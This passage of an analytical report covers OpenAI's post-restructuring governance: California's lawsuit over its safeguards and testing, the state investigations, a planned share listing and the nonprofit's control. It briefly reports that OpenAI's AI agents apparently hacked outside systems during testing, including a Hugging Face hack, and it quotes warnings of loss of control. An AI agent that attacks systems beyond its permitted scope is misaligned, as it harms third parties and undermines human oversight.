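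Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. He claims that it broke California's unfair competition law by misleading the public about its safeguards, and that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning that it endangers many people. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted only the 80 incidents, the nonprofit and the PBC would pay $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count the violations very differently, but an order to change OpenAI's testing would probably matter more than the penalties.

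Bonta could have brought both claims against an AI company that no charity controlled, so the lawsuit is evidence that ordinary law can reach OpenAI, but not that the new structure works. The nonprofit is also a defendant, which is awkward for the structure because the nonprofit was supposed to restrain the PBC on the public's behalf.

Bonta may simply have picked the easier case. To enforce the mission-only rule, he would have to show what directors considered when making a decision. Under unfair competition law, he can rely on what OpenAI told the public and what its agents did. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that he blames "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth ahead of safety. The mission-only rule applies to directors but doesn't directly control the research managers who decide how to run a test.

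The terms provide for quarterly meetings between Bonta's office and senior people from the PBC, but the dispute also casts doubt on how well these meetings work. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reported Bonta's allegations that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, and withheld details of "the full universe of incidents". He would have had less need to fight over documents if the meetings had been working well.

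OpenAI disputes the allegations. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

The lawsuit does answer one doubt, about whether the attorneys general would confront a company this valuable to their states. Bonta sued even though investment in AI had helped California turn a budget deficit into a surplus and half of the venture capital that the state's AI industry attracted was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times.

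Other officials are investigating OpenAI, mostly over harm to users. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded documents on matters such as advertising, health data and children (Lyn, 2026, *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*). The results could change OpenAI's products, but the investigation isn't a way to enforce the nonprofit's mission.

### New investors and a share listing

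OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. Murray and Andhov wrote in May that the company was preparing to list at the end of the year at a valuation of up to $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, a 26% stake would be worth $260 billion, twice its value when the restructuring closed.

New shares will reduce the nonprofit's percentage unless it buys enough of them. If OpenAI issues new shares equal to 10% of the existing ones and the nonprofit buys none, its 26% stake falls to 23.6%, though the stake is worth as much as before if investors pay a fair price. SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring, according to The Conversation, but OpenAI's 26% figure may already account for some of that money.

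The nonprofit can still appoint the PBC's directors and halt a release, no matter how small its stake becomes. The size of the stake matters mainly when other shareholders want to remove a director. In the example, they would need about 87% of their combined votes instead of 90%, so one funding round changes little, though several large ones would change more.

A listing could affect the nonprofit more through the share price. If the SSC halted a release, the shares might fall within minutes, and everyone would see what the decision had cost. A lower price would also hurt the nonprofit, which has committed $25 billion to grants and may have to sell shares to pay for them.

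On the other hand, public investors would be buying shares in a company whose certificate already requires directors to ignore shareholders' interests on safety, so they would find it hard to complain later if directors did so. OpenAI's 2019 investors accepted a similar warning in writing. A listing would also require OpenAI to publish a prospectus, which should reveal more about its directors' business interests and perhaps about the warrant. Ten state attorneys general have already asked the SEC to examine Altman's outside dealings before the listing, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

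### Former employees in 2026

Apart from the trial, none of the seventeen former employees appears to have made a new court filing about the restructuring in 2026. Not For Private Gain, the group Hedley helped lead, continued to press the attorneys general. In its September update, it again called the mission-only rule the most important concession.

Other former staff were more worried about the technology than about the company's structure. In his complaint, Bonta quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned of a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He uses the warning to argue that OpenAI's models need much closer supervision, whoever owns the company.

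Christiano is unusual among the former employees because he can vote on what OpenAI releases. When he joined, he wrote that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem" and that rapid progress in AI had made the SSC's work more important and harder than ever. His first year on the committee will be a better test of the structure than the year before he arrived, if OpenAI or the attorneys general make the committee's decisions public.
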